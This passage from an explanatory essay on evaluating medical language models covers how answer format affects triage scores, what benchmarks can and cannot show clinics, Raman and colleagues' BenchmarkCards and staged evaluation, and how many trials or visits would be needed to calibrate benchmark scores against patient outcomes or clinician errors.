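A second experiment used the original study's 60 basic cases and six models. The models were correct slightly less often with free text (79%) than with the original format (82%). On the four emergencies, they underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original format and 50% with free text. All the free-text answers that underestimated the urgency recommended care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "now". Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department if a certain symptom or reading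 was present, which would often be good advice in a real conversation.

The format matters, but free text isn't always fairer to the models. It's also uncertain which answers are correct. A doctor who reviewed 15 disputed answers agreed with the official one in only 6. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test could easily come from the marking.

### What a benchmark can be used for

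A low benchmark score is more useful to a clinic than a high one, because a model that gives bad advice when it has all the facts is unlikely to give good advice when people leave some out. In Bean's study, the models working alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so a test of that skill would have given good reason not to offer them to the public. The MedQA questions didn't reveal this weakness because they tested a different skill.

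Low average accuracy alone is a poor reason to reject a tool. Epic's first sepsis model was mediocre, but it seems to have helped patients in one hospital. Dangerous errors, such as telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to go to bed, are a better reason to reject a model than an exam score that falls a few points short.

Benchmarks can also be used to check an update to a tool already tested in a trial. Penda could run a new model on the notes from its Kenyan trial and compare the two versions' alerts, errors and response times. If the results are nearly the same, the trial is good evidence about the new version as well. But the check has to be large enough to detect a decline. Experts judged 92% of the old version's advice in red alerts to be safe or mostly safe. Detecting a fall to 90% would take about 3,200 pieces of advice from each version, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial.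 With 300 from each, the check would reliably detect only a fall to about 85% or lower. Having the same experts judge both versions on the same cases would reduce the number needed.

A third use of benchmarks is choosing which model to test in a trial. A hospital with ten candidate models can't run ten outcome trials, and choosing by benchmark is better than choosing at random. But if the higher-scoring of two models is better in use only about three times in four, the top scorer out of ten may well not be the best. The hospital would do better to let staff try the top three or four on realistic cases, then run a trial of the one that helps them most.

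### Testing in stages

Raman and colleagues propose a way to decide how far to trust a benchmark. Its makers would publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that states what the test takes for granted. Anyone who wants to use a model would then check whether the same things hold in their own setting. For the doctors' scenarios in Bean's study, the form would look roughly like this:

| Question | In the benchmark | When the public uses a chatbot |
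|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | Patients write their own messages |
| Is all the necessary information there? | Yes | Patients may leave some out |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Who makes the decision? | The model | The patient |
| What counts as success? | A correct answer from the model | It depends on what the patient does |

The mismatches determine what to test next, in an order that Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation:

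1. Run the benchmark and compare its card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real messages and conversations.
3. Score the model on this sample. If it does much worse than on the benchmark, improve it and test it again.
4. List what the plan assumes about people's decisions and their health, and decide which assumptions matter most and lack evidence.
5. Test those assumptions with experiments on users or a randomised trial.

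The cheap stages come first, so a model that can't interpret patients' messages fails before anyone pays for a trial. A hospital may also be able to make an assumption hold by changing the setting. For example, if patients forget the advice, the hospital could send them reminders.

Raman and colleagues argue that the early stages need only a few samples, but small samples can miss serious problems. If a model does well in 40 of 50 real conversations, its true success rate could be between about 69% and 91%. A developer could therefore conclude that a model that scored 90% on a benchmark does as well in use, when its true success rate is 70%. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions.

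Part of the cost of these stages is paying doctors to mark answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes PrecepTron, a model that marks clinical reasoning. PrecepTron re-marked the answers from five published studies, including two that compared doctors with and without an LLM, and reproduced their findings. Using it could reduce the cost of testing doctors and software together, but it still measures the quality of written reasoning, not what happens to patients.

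### Calibrating scores against trials

To calibrate a benchmark, researchers would have to learn how much patients' health improves with a given rise in the score. They would need trials that measured outcomes, and a benchmark score for the model tested in each one. If trials of higher-scoring models consistently found larger benefits, a developer could use the score to predict a new model's benefit. Researchers validated blood pressure as a stand-in for strokes in the same way, using 123 drug trials.

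A handful of trials would not be enough. The table shows how uncertain an observed correlation of 0.8 would be:

| Number of trials | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Germany's threshold for a highly reliable stand-in is that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation must be at least 0.85. Even with an observed correlation of 0.9, meeting that threshold would take about 85 trials. This estimate assumes that each trial measured its effect exactly, which no trial does.

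Few randomised trials of language models have followed patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues found only 19 randomised trials of any kind. One trial that did follow patients, in Kenya, tested GPT-4o, a model that scored 32% on HealthBench. It provides one benchmark score to compare with an effect on patients, but the estimate of that effect is so uncertain that the benefit could be large or zero. A stroke trial in China can't provide a second comparison, because its software, patients and outcomes were all different. Testing two models in the same trial would avoid those differences, but treatment failure is too rare for a trial of realistic size to tell two similar models apart.

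Researchers could make faster progress by calibrating benchmarks against clinicians' errors, which are far more common than bad outcomes for patients. Telling a 50% error rate from a 46% rate takes about 2,400 visits per model, so testing ten models would take about 24,000 visits, or roughly three weeks' worth at Penda. This would show whether a better benchmark score leads to fewer mistakes in one chain of clinics. Linking those mistakes to patients' health would still require other evidence, and the Nigerian study suggests that experts who judge errors from notes may be misled.

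An experiment like Bean's could do the same for chatbots. Bean's experiment used 600 answers for each of three models. Spreading the same 1,800 answers over 12 models would leave 150 for each. The results for each model would be less precise, but the experiment would be much better for learning whether models with higher benchmark scores have more successful users.

Raman and colleagues also call for a public database of language model trials and the assumptions each trial tested. The database would be more useful if every trial team ran the exact model version from its trial on several public benchmarks and stored the answers. Companies withdraw old models, and after that nobody can score them on new benchmarks.
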